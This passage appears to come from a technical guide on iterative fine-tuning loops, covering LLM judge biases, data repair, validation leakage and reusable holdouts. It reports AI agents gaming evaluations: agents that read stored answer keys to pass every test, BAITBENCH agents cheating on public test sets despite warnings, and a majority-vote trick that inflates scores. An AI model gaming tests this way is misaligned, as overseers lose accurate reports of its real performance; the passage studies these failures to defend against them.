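One remedy for a judge that disagrees with people too often is to rewrite its criteria. Wahi reports six rounds of rewriting for a judge that rated the code in 54 software repositories from 1 to 5. The judge was too lenient. It gave one service a 4 for robustness, where an expert gave it a 1, and praised its conventional naming, although the code leaked memory until the program crashed. It also praised the code in another repository as defensive, although that code silently discarded every error.

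Wahi measured how often the judge's score exactly matched the reference score and how far apart the two scores were on average (the mean absolute error).

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original criteria | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Upper limit on scores for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
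| 4 | Instructions to verify points step by step | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Upper limit on scores for a similar fault in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score, with the same criteria | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore or dilute its criteria, whereas a fixed output format sets the order in which it writes. The explanation is plausible, but the percentages correspond to only 23 to 28 repositories out of 54. The first five rounds differ by at most two repositories, and the last exceeds the first by three. Each figure comes from a single run, with models from one family. The results still show that sensible-looking changes to the criteria can achieve nothing, so a developer should measure the effect of every change.

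Senior engineers set the reference scores for only 15 of the repositories. A model tuned to agree with the engineers to within 0.3 points on average scored the other 39, so for most of the set the table measures agreement between two models rather than with the engineers.

The judge also did better on the cases used to tune it. It matched 80% of the reference scores on those cases, while the same prompt matched 51.9% across all 54 repositories. The 54 include the tuning cases, whose number the paper gives as 15 in one place and 10 in another, so agreement on the rest must have been about 41% to 45%. Overfitting probably explains much of this gap, but the change from human to model-made reference scores may explain some of it.

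The software around the judge needs testing too. In an early version of the system, a language model that was rewriting the judge's prompt replaced all the criteria with a placeholder. The judge's output then contained no scores, and the program that read it filled in a 3 for each missing score without any warning. Because most human scores were close to 3, the mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken prompt. The program should therefore record missing scores as missing and stop the run if there are more than a few.

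Wahi responded to these failures by taking the final decision away from the judge. In his later system, which improves prompts, a language model reviews each proposed change, but simple mechanical checks can block a change it approves. A change stays only if the measured pass rate does not fall. Over about 50 iterations, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The reviewing model had approved six of these, which then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

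He also recommends including a test that an agent can pass only by cheating, so that a perfect score signals cheating. He got the idea by accident, when agents that had found stored answer keys passed all 47 tests in one set, including a faulty one with an absurd expected answer. Without access to those files, the same agent setup passed 68.1%.

### Biases that reach the training data

Random errors in a judge's verdicts partly cancel out over many examples, but a bias pushes all the verdicts in the same direction. When the judge's grades decide which examples enter the training set, the target model learns that bias.

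Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, list three well-documented biases: judges respond to the order of the answers, to length and fluency regardless of quality, and to whether an answer comes from their own model family. Choosing a more capable judge does not remove these biases.

The order of the answers can affect the verdict whenever a judge picks the better of two, for instance when it decides which of two rewrites to train on. Feng and colleagues showed three small models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The most consistent model gave mismatched verdicts on 25.3% of pairs, and the least consistent on 76.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which are much stronger, were still inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult pairs. In the difficult set, one model had written all the answers to a question, much as when a judge compares a candidate's answers with each other.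 The usual remedy is to ask in both orders, as Jiang and colleagues did in *Lion*, and to treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. Grading each answer alone avoids the problem.

Length bias affects single grades too. Suppose half of the new examples are long and half are short, all are equally good, and the judge passes 95% of the long ones but only 80% of the short ones. Of the examples that pass, 54% are long. If each round's new examples have the same mix of lengths as those that passed the round before, long examples make up 70% of those that pass the fifth round. The company can check for this bias beforehand by padding some answers that its expert has passed and seeing whether the judge's verdicts change.

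Self-preference is a direct problem if the judge grades examples it wrote. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a less obvious version in *Preference Leakage*, where the judge favours a target model that learned from data written by a model related to the judge. They count the judge and the data writer as related if they are the same model, if one descends from the other through training, or if they belong to the same family.

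Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged comparisons between the resulting students. To measure the bias for a pair of judges, Li and colleagues calculated the percentage by which each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under the two judges, and averaged this over the two students. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good, this score would mean that each won about 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other's.

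The LLaMA and Gemini pair scored 16.4%, while the GPT-4o and LLaMA pair scored −0.1%. The measure only detects differences between two judges, so a score near zero could mean either that both were unbiased or that both favoured the same style. The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, and the smallest student in each model family tested showed the most bias. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up superficial features such as formatting. This is a concern for these loops, which often train small models.

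Preference leakage especially distorts the comparison between the original model and the first candidate. Only the candidate has been trained on text in the data writer's style, so its score may rise even if its answers are no better. The simplest precaution is to use a judge and a data writer from different developers. Li and colleagues found the bias strongest on subjective questions, so a narrow factual criterion, such as whether the answer is still Canberra, should also reduce it.

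### Recalibrating a judge

A judge that agrees with people at the start of a run may not do so later. Kleinkop and colleagues call this judge drift. It can happen even when the judge stays the same, because the cases it evaluates change, as they do with every new candidate in a training loop.

Researchers tested ways of updating a judge's prompt, using conversations between customers and shopping chatbots that people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judge evaluated 500 conversation turns in order, and the system updated the judge's prompt at six fixed points. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the distribution of the human scores. In one method, Rubric Synthesis, a stronger model reads recent cases with their human scores and writes twelve new sets of criteria, six from scratch and six by revising the current set. The system then tries all twelve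 and the current set on the same small batch and keeps the best.

In one version of this method, with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge and one type of shift, the updated prompt's error was 58% lower than the original prompt's just before the shift, 12% higher just after it, and 25% lower after the last update. The updated prompt probably lost its advantage at the shift because the updates had tailored the criteria to the earlier cases, although the experiment does not establish this. All twelve tested combinations of judge and method lost some of their advantage at the shift. By the end, all were better than the original prompt, but most had not regained their full earlier advantage. The best method differed between the two judge models.

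Updating when errors rose worked better than a fixed schedule. When the system reacted to the judge's error over the latest 20 turns, Rubric Synthesis had an overall error of 0.47 points, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. These figures come from one dataset with three runs per condition, and they depend on having a correct human score immediately after every turn. The company would have far fewer human grades, and they would arrive late.

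Recalibrating the judge also makes it harder to compare candidates from different rounds, because a new judge prompt changes the sensitivity and specificity behind every rate. A chatbot operator can mostly ignore this problem, but the company has to make those comparisons. It should therefore keep the judge fixed for as long as the judge's agreement with the expert stays high. If it has to change the prompt, it should measure sensitivity and specificity again on fresh test items and regrade the saved answers of all earlier candidates.

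## Turning errors into new training examples

Grading gives the company a list of 90 failed answers, 80 from conversations in which the user is wrong and 10 from conversations in which the user is right. How the data should change depends on why each answer was marked as failed, which the list does not show, and in some cases the assistant did nothing wrong.

### Finding the cause

The reference answer may be wrong. Suppose the assistant in a validation conversation first names Nur-Sultan as the capital of Kazakhstan, the user objects that it is Astana, and the assistant agrees. The judge fails the assistant for agreeing because the company classified the user as mistaken. But Kazakhstan restored the name Astana in 2022, so the user is right. The company should move the conversation to the half of the validation set where the user is right and regrade the saved answers from all earlier candidates.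 If nobody notices the mistake, the data writer will produce examples that teach the assistant to defend outdated facts.

The grade may be wrong too. At the error rates measured earlier, about 6 of the 80 failures are good answers that the judge wrongly failed. These require no change to the training data, but if the judge makes the same kind of mistake several times, its criteria are worth revisiting. *LoopTool* combines both checks by having a judge decide whether the label, the model's answer, both or neither is wrong in each training example.

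If the reference and the grade are correct, the company should find out whether the assistant knows the fact. The existing conversations don't show this, because the company wrote the first answer, "Canberra", into them. It can instead ask the assistant for the capital of Australia in ten new conversations. If the assistant usually names Sydney, it lacks the knowledge or the skill to find it, and training it to stand firm would only teach it to defend statements it has no basis for. Giving it a reference source to consult would help more.

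When the assistant does know the fact, the error probably comes from the training set. The company searches the set for similar conversations. If it finds none, the set doesn't cover the situation. If some show the assistant keeping its answer and others show it giving in, the examples conflict. Old help-desk conversations are a likely source of conflicts, because staff often apologise to a customer before checking who is right.

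### Grouping failures and testing the groups

An example written for a single failure may fix little else, so the company groups the remaining failures into categories. In 45 of the 80, the user cites an authority. Whether that is linked to failure depends on how often users cite authorities when the assistant doesn't fail. If 60 of the 200 mistaken users cite one, the assistant failed with 75% of those users and 25% of the rest. If 112 do, it failed with about 40% of both groups, so citing an authority isn't linked to failure.

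Even the difference between 75% and 25% could have another cause. Users who cite authorities may also write longer and more insistent messages. To find out, the company has the data writer produce 40 new conversations about facts outside the validation set, each in two versions. The user says "my professor told me it's the tibia" in one version and "it's the tibia" in the other. If the assistant gives in 30 times out of 40 with the professor and 11 times without, citing the professor makes it more likely to give in, by 47.5 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 28 to 67. If it gives in 30 times and 28 times, the company has to look for a cause that both versions share.

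Smaller tests can find serious problems but cannot rank them. Zhang and colleagues generate 20 harmful and 20 harmless queries for each category. If a model fails 12 of 20, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

A category also needs the right level of detail. "Assistant gives in to users" covers every failure, so it doesn't help the data writer decide what to write. "User claims a professor said that Australia's capital is Sydney" is too narrow, because it just restates one validation question. "User cites a false authority" is more useful, because the data writer can vary the authority, the subject and the tone while keeping the feature that causes the failure.

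### Five ways to change the data

The data writer can add, rewrite, relabel, reweight or remove examples.

Adding new examples is appropriate when errors come from gaps in the training data. The examples should vary everything except the feature that defines the error category. Otherwise, the assistant may learn to handle cases involving professors but still fail on those involving doctors. The data writer can get facts wrong, so another model or a person should check the answer to each new question.

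Rewriting suits an example whose answer is correct but poorly expressed. If a training answer is only "No, it's Canberra", a rewrite might keep the city and add that Parliament sits there. Relabelling keeps the question and replaces a wrong answer. For example, a help-desk conversation in which the agent agreed with a mistaken customer becomes useful once the final reply is changed to correct the mistake.

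Reweighting suits examples that are all correct but present in the wrong proportions. Candidate A in the earlier table gave in to only 4% of mistaken users but rejected 20% of valid corrections, so it probably saw too many examples of standing firm. The company can give each example j a weight wⱼ in the loss:

L = − Σⱼ wⱼ log p(yⱼ | xⱼ)

An example with a weight of 2 counts as much as two copies. Weights also set how much of the training goes to the repair and how much to preserving what the model should retain. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the training data into new safety examples, examples from earlier safety training, and general tasks such as mathematics problems. The search for a training recipe sets the share of each.

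Removal suits examples that are beyond repair or that contradict better ones. Adding good examples is a slow way to outweigh bad ones. Take a group of nearly identical training conversations, and let q be the share in which the assistant keeps its answer. If the model keeps its answer with probability p, its average loss on that choice is

− q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = q. If the assistant gives in in 30 of 100 such conversations, the model that fits the data best gives in 30% of the time. To bring this down to 5% by adding good examples, the company would need another 500. Removing or relabelling the 30 bad ones brings it to zero. Real models also learn from less similar examples, so the figures are only a guide, but they show why a data writer that can only add is at a disadvantage.

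The same formula shows how many harmless counterparts the misleading queries need. If 100 new examples mention a professor and the professor is wrong in all of them, a model can fit them perfectly by keeping its answer whenever the word "professor" appears. If the professor is right in 10 of them, the lowest average loss a model can reach using that word alone is 0.33. If the professor is right in 50, that loss rises to 0.69, the same as for a coin toss, and the model can improve only by telling true claims from false ones. Zheng and colleagues similarly describe the paired requests in A3 as a way to teach distinctions that hold beyond particular attack patterns.

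The two examples in a pair should differ as little as possible except in who is right. If the data writer makes mistaken users rude and correct users polite, the assistant can learn to judge a claim by how polite the user is.

### One failure from start to finish

In one of the 45 failures, the assistant names Canberra as Australia's capital, the user replies that a geography professor says it is Sydney, and the assistant apologises and agrees. The reference answer is correct, and a person reads the reply and confirms that the assistant changed its answer. When asked the plain question ten times, the assistant says Canberra every time. The training set contains no conversations in which a user cites someone else, so the company records the cause as missing coverage and puts the failure in the category "user cites a false authority", which has already passed the test with fresh queries.

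The failed conversation stays in the validation set. The data writer receives the category's description and a list of facts that the company has reserved for training. It chooses the fact about the longest bone in the human body and writes two conversations. In one, the assistant names the femur, the user says an anatomy instructor taught the class it was the tibia, and the assistant keeps its answer, adding that the tibia is the second longest. In the other, the assistant first names the tibia, the user says the instructor taught the class it was the femur, and the assistant accepts the correction.

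The counterpart contains a false statement by the assistant, that the tibia is the longest bone. The company has to exclude this first answer from the loss, because software that computes the loss on every assistant message would train the assistant to repeat the error. In the loss formula, the first answer belongs to the prompt x, and only the final reply is the answer y.

Another model then checks the facts and grades both final replies. If they pass, the data writer produces more pairs with other subjects and authorities. Each pair teaches the same distinction, so a mistake in the template would spread to all of them. For that reason, it is worth having a person read the first few.

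### What the data writer may see

In this example, the data writer received a description but not the failed conversation. It could instead have received the conversation, or only the candidate's score. More information speeds up the repair but lets more of the validation set leak into the training data.

A data writer who sees only a score has to find the fault by experiment. If there are eight plausible categories and each takes a training run to test, it may take eight runs to find the one that could have been identified immediately from a description of the errors. The benefit is that a score reveals little about the test questions. The number of correct answers out of 400 has 401 possible values, so it conveys less than nine bits of information per round. A pass or fail for each question can convey up to 400 bits, and the text of the failed conversations far more. A score still leaks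 some information over many rounds, because the writer keeps changes that happen to suit these particular questions.

Existing systems differ in how much information about errors they pass to the data writer. One environment in DataEnvGym, by Khan and colleagues, provides a list of individual errors, while another provides performance by skill. In A3, the agent that proposes new categories receives the failure rates of earlier ones along with example queries. Zheng and colleagues separate training data from evaluation more strictly. They draw training examples from successful attacks on the current model and use a separate validation set only to measure how much each training recipe reduces the attacks' success rate.

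Giving the data writer the failed validation conversations can make the validation score nearly useless. Suppose the writer paraphrases each of the 80 failures several times. After retraining, the assistant handles 76 of them correctly and still passes the other 120 conversations. Its measured safety failure rate is now 2% (4 of 200), but it might still give in to a quarter of similar users in new conversations.

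Descriptions can also leak, because a language model that summarises failures may quote them. The company should strip out names, numbers and quotations before the data writer sees the summary. The data writer may also produce a validation question without having seen it. Mistaking Sydney for Australia's capital, Canberra, is a stock example of a common mistake, so a model asked for common mistakes is likely to produce this one. The list of reserved facts guards against this.

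To measure leakage, the company can divide its validation conversations into an open half, whose failures it analyses, and a closed half, which it only scores. If the safety failure rate after several rounds is 3% on 100 open conversations with mistaken users and 14% on 100 closed ones, the difference is too large to put down to chance. This split leaves the company with only half as many failures to learn from. It still needs the held-out set, because the closed half's scores influence which candidates the company keeps.

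### New examples from training errors

A data writer can see errors on the training questions in full without learning anything about the validation set. *LLM2LLM*, by Lee and colleagues, works this way. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on a few original examples and tested it on those same examples. For each example the model still got wrong, GPT-3.5 wrote a new one that tested the same idea with different content. They added the new examples to the training set, retrained the original model, and repeated this for ten rounds.

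The loop improved accuracy most when training data were scarce. With 74 examples from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, ordinary fine-tuning gave 1.0% accuracy on the test set. After the loop added 391 examples, accuracy was 19.6%. With all 7,473 GSM8K training examples, the loop raised accuracy from 36.0% to 41.2%. With all 45,000 examples from the legal dataset CaseHOLD, it raised accuracy only from 87.9% to 88.1%.

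Lee and colleagues also tested three design choices, starting from 100 original examples in each dataset.

| Version of the method | GSM8K: examples added | GSM8K: accuracy | CaseHOLD: examples added | CaseHOLD: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 471 | 23.7% | 198 | 64.5% |
| All new examples written in one step | 490 | 16.3% | 276 | 59.9% |
| Generated examples also used as sources | 4,302 | 18.3% | 351 | 63.8% |
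| Training continued from the last round's model | 230 | 14.7% | 154 | 60.5% |

The one-step version is the most direct test of looping. It generates several variations on each error the first trained model makes. In the full method, each new batch targets examples that the model still gets wrong after the previous batch. The one-step version added slightly more data but did worse than the full method on both datasets.

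The next comparison concerns which examples may serve as sources. In the full method, GPT-3.5 writes new examples only from original ones. If it may also build on its own earlier examples, the dataset grows much faster. With n original examples and a share p of answers wrong in every round, the two versions contain after j rounds

n(1 + j · p) examples when only originals serve as sources

n(1 + p)ʲ examples when generated ones do too

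For n = 100, p = 0.47 and ten rounds, this gives 570 and about 4,700, close to the actual totals of 571 and 4,402 on GSM8K. The extra data made the model worse. Lee and colleagues had noticed logical errors in some generated examples, and generating new examples from those can pass the errors on. Generating only from human-written examples also keeps each new example within one step of real data.

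Training afresh in every round did much better than continuing from the last model, but the two versions also trained on different amounts of data. A model that has trained on the same 100 examples for several rounds has partly memorised them, so it makes fewer errors on them and GPT-3.5 writes fewer new examples. On GSM8K the continued version received less than half as many new examples as the version trained afresh, so the table doesn't show how much of the nine-point gap came from the smaller dataset rather than the continued training.

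That memorisation also limits the whole method. In ten rounds, 2,250 original CaseHOLD examples produced only 423 new ones. An assistant that answers its training conversations perfectly may still give in to new users, and checking for errors on the training set would not reveal this.

Targeting helped less consistently than the main results suggest. In a rival method, a language model rephrases all the examples, whether or not the target model gets them wrong. With 500 new examples, this method reached 18.1% on GSM8K, more than five points below LLM2LLM, but on CaseHOLD it was only about one point behind. Lee and colleagues also tested adding real examples in place of generated ones. On GSM8K, 471 real examples gave 19.9% accuracy, less than the generated ones did. On TREC, which involves classifying questions by type, 138 real examples gave 89.2%, compared with 78.8% for 135 generated ones.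 A company that can cheaply collect more real conversations should try that first.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the new examples. With 74 original examples from GSM8K, accuracy was 11.8% when Llama-2-70B wrote the new ones and 19.8% when GPT-4-Turbo did. Llama-2-70B, the weaker model, wrote less varied examples.

### Replacing doubtful answers

LLM2LLM treats the original answers as correct, but they are often wrong, particularly when hurried people or weak models wrote them. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) use the model itself to find replacements.

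Each round splits the training set in half and trains one model on each half. Each model then answers the questions in the half it has not seen, because a model that has trained on a wrong answer tends to repeat it. An annotator, either a person or a small model, compares every new answer with the existing one. The new answers it prefers replace the old ones, starting with the most confident choices, for up to 15% of the dataset per round. A fresh copy of the base model then trains on the whole revised dataset. In tests on GSM8K, a limit of 5% made progress too slow, while higher limits tended to make the results less stable.

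Ye and colleagues compared this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same kind of comparison to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. To imitate unreliable supervision, they had a 2-billion-parameter model write the training answers for a 7-billion-parameter model, and built the annotator from the same smaller model. Accuracy on GSM8K changed as follows.

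| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |

Three DPO variants designed to tolerate noisy comparisons ended between 33.9% and 35.3%. Refinement also beat DPO in three other settings, which covered larger models, database queries and a mix of ordinary and unsafe instructions.

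Ye and colleagues attribute this result to DPO's penalty for moving too far from its starting model. When comparisons are unreliable, they argue, a weak penalty lets the model learn the annotator's mistakes, while a strong one prevents it from unlearning mistakes in the original training answers. Refinement starts again from the base model each time, so errors removed from the dataset don't carry over to the next model. This advantage depends on poor supervision, however, and DPO did improve the model when comparisons were always correct.

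The comparisons are essential even when they are unreliable. Replacing the same share of answers without asking the annotator made the model worse in all four settings.

In a study with human workers, each of 1,000 instructions was answered in one to two minutes, and workers had up to a minute to compare each answer with the model's. One worker was asked to explain random forests, a machine learning method, but described woodland missing from maps. Another worker chose the model's correct explanation instead. Over two rounds, refinement again improved the model more than DPO. Workers chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, so the benefit may fade as the dataset improves.

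According to Ye and colleagues, the dataset gets better as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. That is true if the new answers are as accurate as the old ones, but not always otherwise. Let a be the share of old answers that are correct, b the share of new answers that are correct, and c the chance that the annotator picks the correct answer when only one of the two is correct. If errors in the old and new answers are independent, the accuracy of the compared answers changes by

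c · b · (1 − a) − (1 − c) · a · (1 − b)

Suppose 95% of the company's training answers are already correct, while its assistant's new answers are correct 80% of the time. The change is then positive only if c exceeds 83%, so an annotator that is right 75% of the time would make the dataset worse. When its data is already good, the company should consider replacing only answers it has a specific reason to doubt, such as those that conflict with other examples.

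### Rewriting until the judge objects

A correct answer may still be clumsy or incomplete. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) improves such answers one version at a time. A language model criticises an answer and rewrites it, then acts as judge and compares the two versions for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If it judges the rewrite better, it tries to improve that version in turn, up to a limit of ten attempts. Otherwise, the process stops and keeps the earlier version. Unlike the loop, this procedure does not depend on the target model's errors, but a data writer can use it for any answer that needs rewriting.

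Without a judge, the rewrites grew longer and did not reliably improve. The fifth version beat the second in only 33% of comparisons, versus 81% with a judge. The 81% figure is partly circular, because an answer reaches its fifth version only if a judge has approved each rewrite.

Judgments became less reliable as the answers improved. When Cayir and colleagues repeated the comparisons with the two versions in random order, the judge always preferred the first rewrite to the original. Within four rewrites, its agreement with its own earlier choices fell to 80%. Agreement was close to 50% for the last accepted version and the rejected one after it, so the decision to stop is little better than chance. If rewrites have stopped making a difference and the judge accepts each one half the time, it will accept one more on average before the process ends. One needless rewrite does little harm to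 a single answer, but if such rewrites tend to add a sentence, they make answers longer across the whole dataset.

Cayir and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama models on a public dataset of 78,000 queries, once with the original answers and once with the refined ones. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, the smaller model scored 6.3 before any fine-tuning, 6.9 with the original answers and 7.5 with the refined ones. The advertised gain of 19% is measured from the score before fine-tuning. Compared with fine-tuning on the original answers, refinement raised the smaller model's score by about 9% and the larger model's by only about 2%, from 8.4 to 8.6.

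GPT-4 preferred the smaller model trained on refined answers in 61.6% of direct comparisons and the larger one in 68.5%, according to the results table, although the paper's introduction gives 70% and 75%. Judges from three developers other than Meta all favoured the refined data, so the gain doesn't just reflect one judge's bias. But the highest win rates for both models, 69.3% and 72.1%, came from Llama 3.3-70B, which Cayir and colleagues name as refiner and judge, and preference leakage would produce this pattern.

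A check against known facts can stop a rewrite that a judge would approve for its style. In *Audited Reasoning Refinement*, Bhattacharyya, Riazi and Rooshenas (2025) had GPT-4o improve explanations of mistakes in database diagrams. They had planted the mistakes, so they could count both the real mistakes and the false claims in each explanation. GPT-4o first removed false claims and added missed mistakes until the F1 score settled. It then polished the style, but stopped if the F1 score fell. The company can apply the same rule with less effort by rejecting any rewrite that no longer states the correct fact.

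## Retraining, choosing among candidates and stopping

Once the data writer has changed the dataset, the company trains a new candidate. It has to decide which weights to start from and, after several rounds, which candidate to keep.

### Starting afresh or continuing

Training can start from the original assistant and use the whole revised dataset, or continue from the last candidate and use only the new examples. Continuing takes less compute. Suppose the first dataset has 2,000 examples and each of ten further rounds adds 200. With one pass over the data per round, continued training processes 4,000 examples, while fresh starts process 2,000 + 2,200 + … + 4,000 = 33,000, about eight times as many. This difference hardly matters for a model that trains in half an hour, but for a large model it may determine which method the company chooses. The saving shrinks if the company mixes old examples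 back in to preserve what the model learned from them.

Candidates are easier to compare if each one is trained from the same starting weights with the same settings, because any difference in their answers then comes from the data or from chance, such as the order of the examples. The company can measure the effect of chance by training two candidates on the same dataset. A candidate that continues from an earlier one is harder to compare, because it has had more training and its behaviour depends on every previous dataset and their order.

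Fresh starts also stop errors from building up in the weights, as Ye and colleagues argued about their label refinement. If the data writer adds 50 conversations in round 3 in which the assistant wrongly rejects a valid correction, and the company deletes them in round 4, a candidate trained afresh never sees them. If the company instead continued training the round 3 model, it would need an unknown number of new examples to undo the habit. Atreja and colleagues always restart from the base model so that going back to an earlier dataset also restores the earlier behaviour. They did not test continued training, and the LLM2LLM comparison doesn't settle the question.

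However, a model retrained from the base model learns only what the current dataset contains. When Pioneer Agent repairs a model that was already fine-tuned, it restarts from the base model but replays only 10% to 20% of the earlier training data. That might be enough to keep a fine-tuned model from forgetting its earlier training, but a model restarted from the base is never trained on the other 80% to 90%. The two case studies of deployed models don't test this, because both began with base models. The company should keep every earlier example that is still correct.

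### The best of thirty equal candidates

Suppose the judge is perfect and the company has trained thirty candidates, each of which truly gives in to 10% of mistaken users. It tests each on 200 queries. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.10 × 0.90/200) = 2.1 percentage points

If the thirty results are independent, the lowest will on average be about

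p − 2.04 · √(p(1 − p)/n) = 5.7%

where 2.04 is the average value of the largest of thirty draws from a standard normal distribution. (An exact calculation, without the normal approximation, gives 5.9%.) The winner appears to have nearly halved the failure rate, but on new questions it would fail 10% of the time like the others.

The same effect applies to hard limits. One such candidate has a 0.35% chance of scoring below 5%, but at least one of thirty has a 10% chance of doing so. Adding candidates worsens the problem only slowly, and the best of 100 would show about 4.7%. Adding queries helps more, and with 800 queries the best of thirty would show 7.8%. Zhang and colleagues, who also chose among thirty iterations, also reported results on a separate set of categories.

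In practice the results are not independent, because all the candidates answer the same questions, and a set that happens to contain many hard ones makes every candidate look worse. If ρ is the correlation between two candidates' failures on the same question, the part of the error that differs between candidates shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.5 the best of thirty would show about 6.9%. The rest of the error, about 1.5 points in either direction, shifts all thirty scores together, so it doesn't affect the ranking and can't be detected by comparing candidates.

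Candidates also differ in quality, which makes selection worthwhile. Suppose their true failure rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and their errors are independent. The lowest measured failure rate would then be about 4%, but that candidate's true rate would be about 7.2%. The company would gain 2.8 points rather than the measured 6. With 800 queries, the lowest measured rate would be about 5.4% and that candidate's true rate about 6.4%, so the company would get a better candidate and a more accurate estimate of its failure rate.

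### What changes when earlier scores guide later candidates

So far, the company could have built all thirty candidates before testing any of them. In the loop, each candidate's score influences how the company builds the next one, which can produce much larger errors.

If the answers to 200 yes-or-no questions come from coin tosses, no model can have an expected score above 50%. Suppose an agent submits 100 sets of random guesses and learns the score of each. The best set will score about 59%. The agent can do better by reversing the answers in every set that scored below 50% and then answering each question by a majority vote of all 100 sets. With k sets and n questions, the vote scores about Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 71% here. On new questions, the same procedure still averages 50%.

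*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on three tasks, one of which involved coin tosses. The agents tried to raise their score on a public test set, and a hidden set was used to check how much of the gain was real. On the coin-toss task, the runs that LLM judges classified as cheating scored a median of 25 points higher on the public set than on the hidden one. For the other runs the median gap was half a point, though 69% of them still did worse on the hidden set. The judges saw the hidden scores, which explains part of this contrast.

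The agents had the public answers in their files, with instructions to use them only through the scoring program. Across all three tasks, a prompt warning against shortcuts reduced the cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The company should therefore store its closed validation questions (the half it scores without analysing the failures) where its agent can't read them.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* why ordinary confidence intervals fail here. The intervals assume that the model is independent of the test questions, but it no longer is once earlier scores on those questions have shaped it. They list tuning settings and deciding when to stop among the common causes of this dependence.

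One of their arguments bounds the risk of a misleading score by counting the possible candidates. If everything the company has learned from a set of questions fits into k bits, the scores can have led it to at most 2ᵏ different candidates. The chance of a badly misleading score is then at most 2ᵏ times the chance for a candidate fixed in advance. For a fixed candidate, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of an error of τ or more at 2·exp(−2nτ²). The table applies these formulas to the company's case. Its last row uses Thresholdout, a method explained below.

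| How the company uses the questions | Questions sufficient for errors under 5 points, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One candidate, tested once | 740 |
| Thirty candidates, all fixed in advance | 1,420 |
| Thirty candidates, each built after learning only whether earlier ones passed | 4,900 |
| Thirty candidates, each built after learning earlier exact scores | 67,500 |
| Thirty candidates, with new questions for each | 42,600 in total |
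| Thirty candidates, with Thresholdout | 600,000 |

These numbers cover the worst case, including an agent that deliberately exploits the scores. For one candidate with a failure rate near 10%, the usual calculation gives about 140 questions instead of 740. Comparing the rows is more useful than the exact figures. Reporting only pass or fail instead of an exact score reduces the number of questions needed more than tenfold.

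### The reusable holdout

Thresholdout is the method that Dwork and colleagues propose for using one holdout set many times. In the company's terms, it compares a candidate's results on the open validation questions with those on the closed ones:

1. Compute the candidate's failure rate on both sets.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold T, adjusted by a little random noise, report the rate on the open set.
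3. Otherwise, report the rate on the closed set with random noise added, and deduct one from a budget B.
4. Refuse further queries once the budget reaches zero.

As long as the candidates don't overfit the open set, each answer reveals only that the two rates are close. The noise hides the influence of any single closed question, so an agent can't piece together the answers as in the coin-toss example. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, a theory for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual.

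The guarantee is that, for each candidate, the closed-set rate lies within τ of the true rate with probability at least 1 − β. A sufficient condition on the number of closed questions is

n ≥ max( 2B/(στ), ln(6/β)/τ² )

where σ sets the amount of noise. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with n, provided that the number that overfit grows no faster than about n². This is a remarkable result, because the company doesn't have to restrict how it builds candidates at all. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had dealt with the harder problem of answering every query from the protected data. There the number of questions has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of queries, and no efficient method can do much better.

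The guarantee is of little use for a small validation set. With thirty candidates and the 5-point error and 95% confidence from the table, the settings that Dwork and colleagues prescribe give σ ≈ 0.000067. Even a budget of one requires about 600,000 questions. By these bounds, using new questions for every candidate would require fewer questions in total for up to roughly 400 candidates. The loop would also use up the budget quickly, because the data writer works from failures on the open questions, which is likely to create a gap between the two sets within a few rounds.

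### Cheaper precautions

A company with a few hundred questions can apply the principle without using the algorithm. It can test a candidate on the closed set only if the candidate does well on the open set, and tell the data writer only whether the candidate passed.

The company can also write new validation questions from the same categories every few rounds. Scores on old and new questions aren't directly comparable, but the company keeps its candidates and can retest the leading ones on the new questions. If it tests the three best of the thirty equal candidates on 800 new queries, the best of the three will score about 9.1%, much closer to the true 10% than the 5.7% from the first test.

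When two candidates answer the same questions, the company should compare them question by question. Suppose the first fails 20 of 200 questions and the second fails 14, with 12 failures in common. The first fails 8 that the second passes, and the second fails 2 that the first passes. Their failure rates differ by 3 points, with a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 2.8 if each had answered its own 200 questions. Even so, if the candidates were equally good, the ten questions on which they differ would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 11% of the time. The second candidate is probably better, but that risk of error is too high when the company will make dozens of such comparisons.

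The company can rely on the final held-out test only once. If it returns to the loop because the result is disappointing, the test questions become validation questions, and the next attempt needs a new held-out set.

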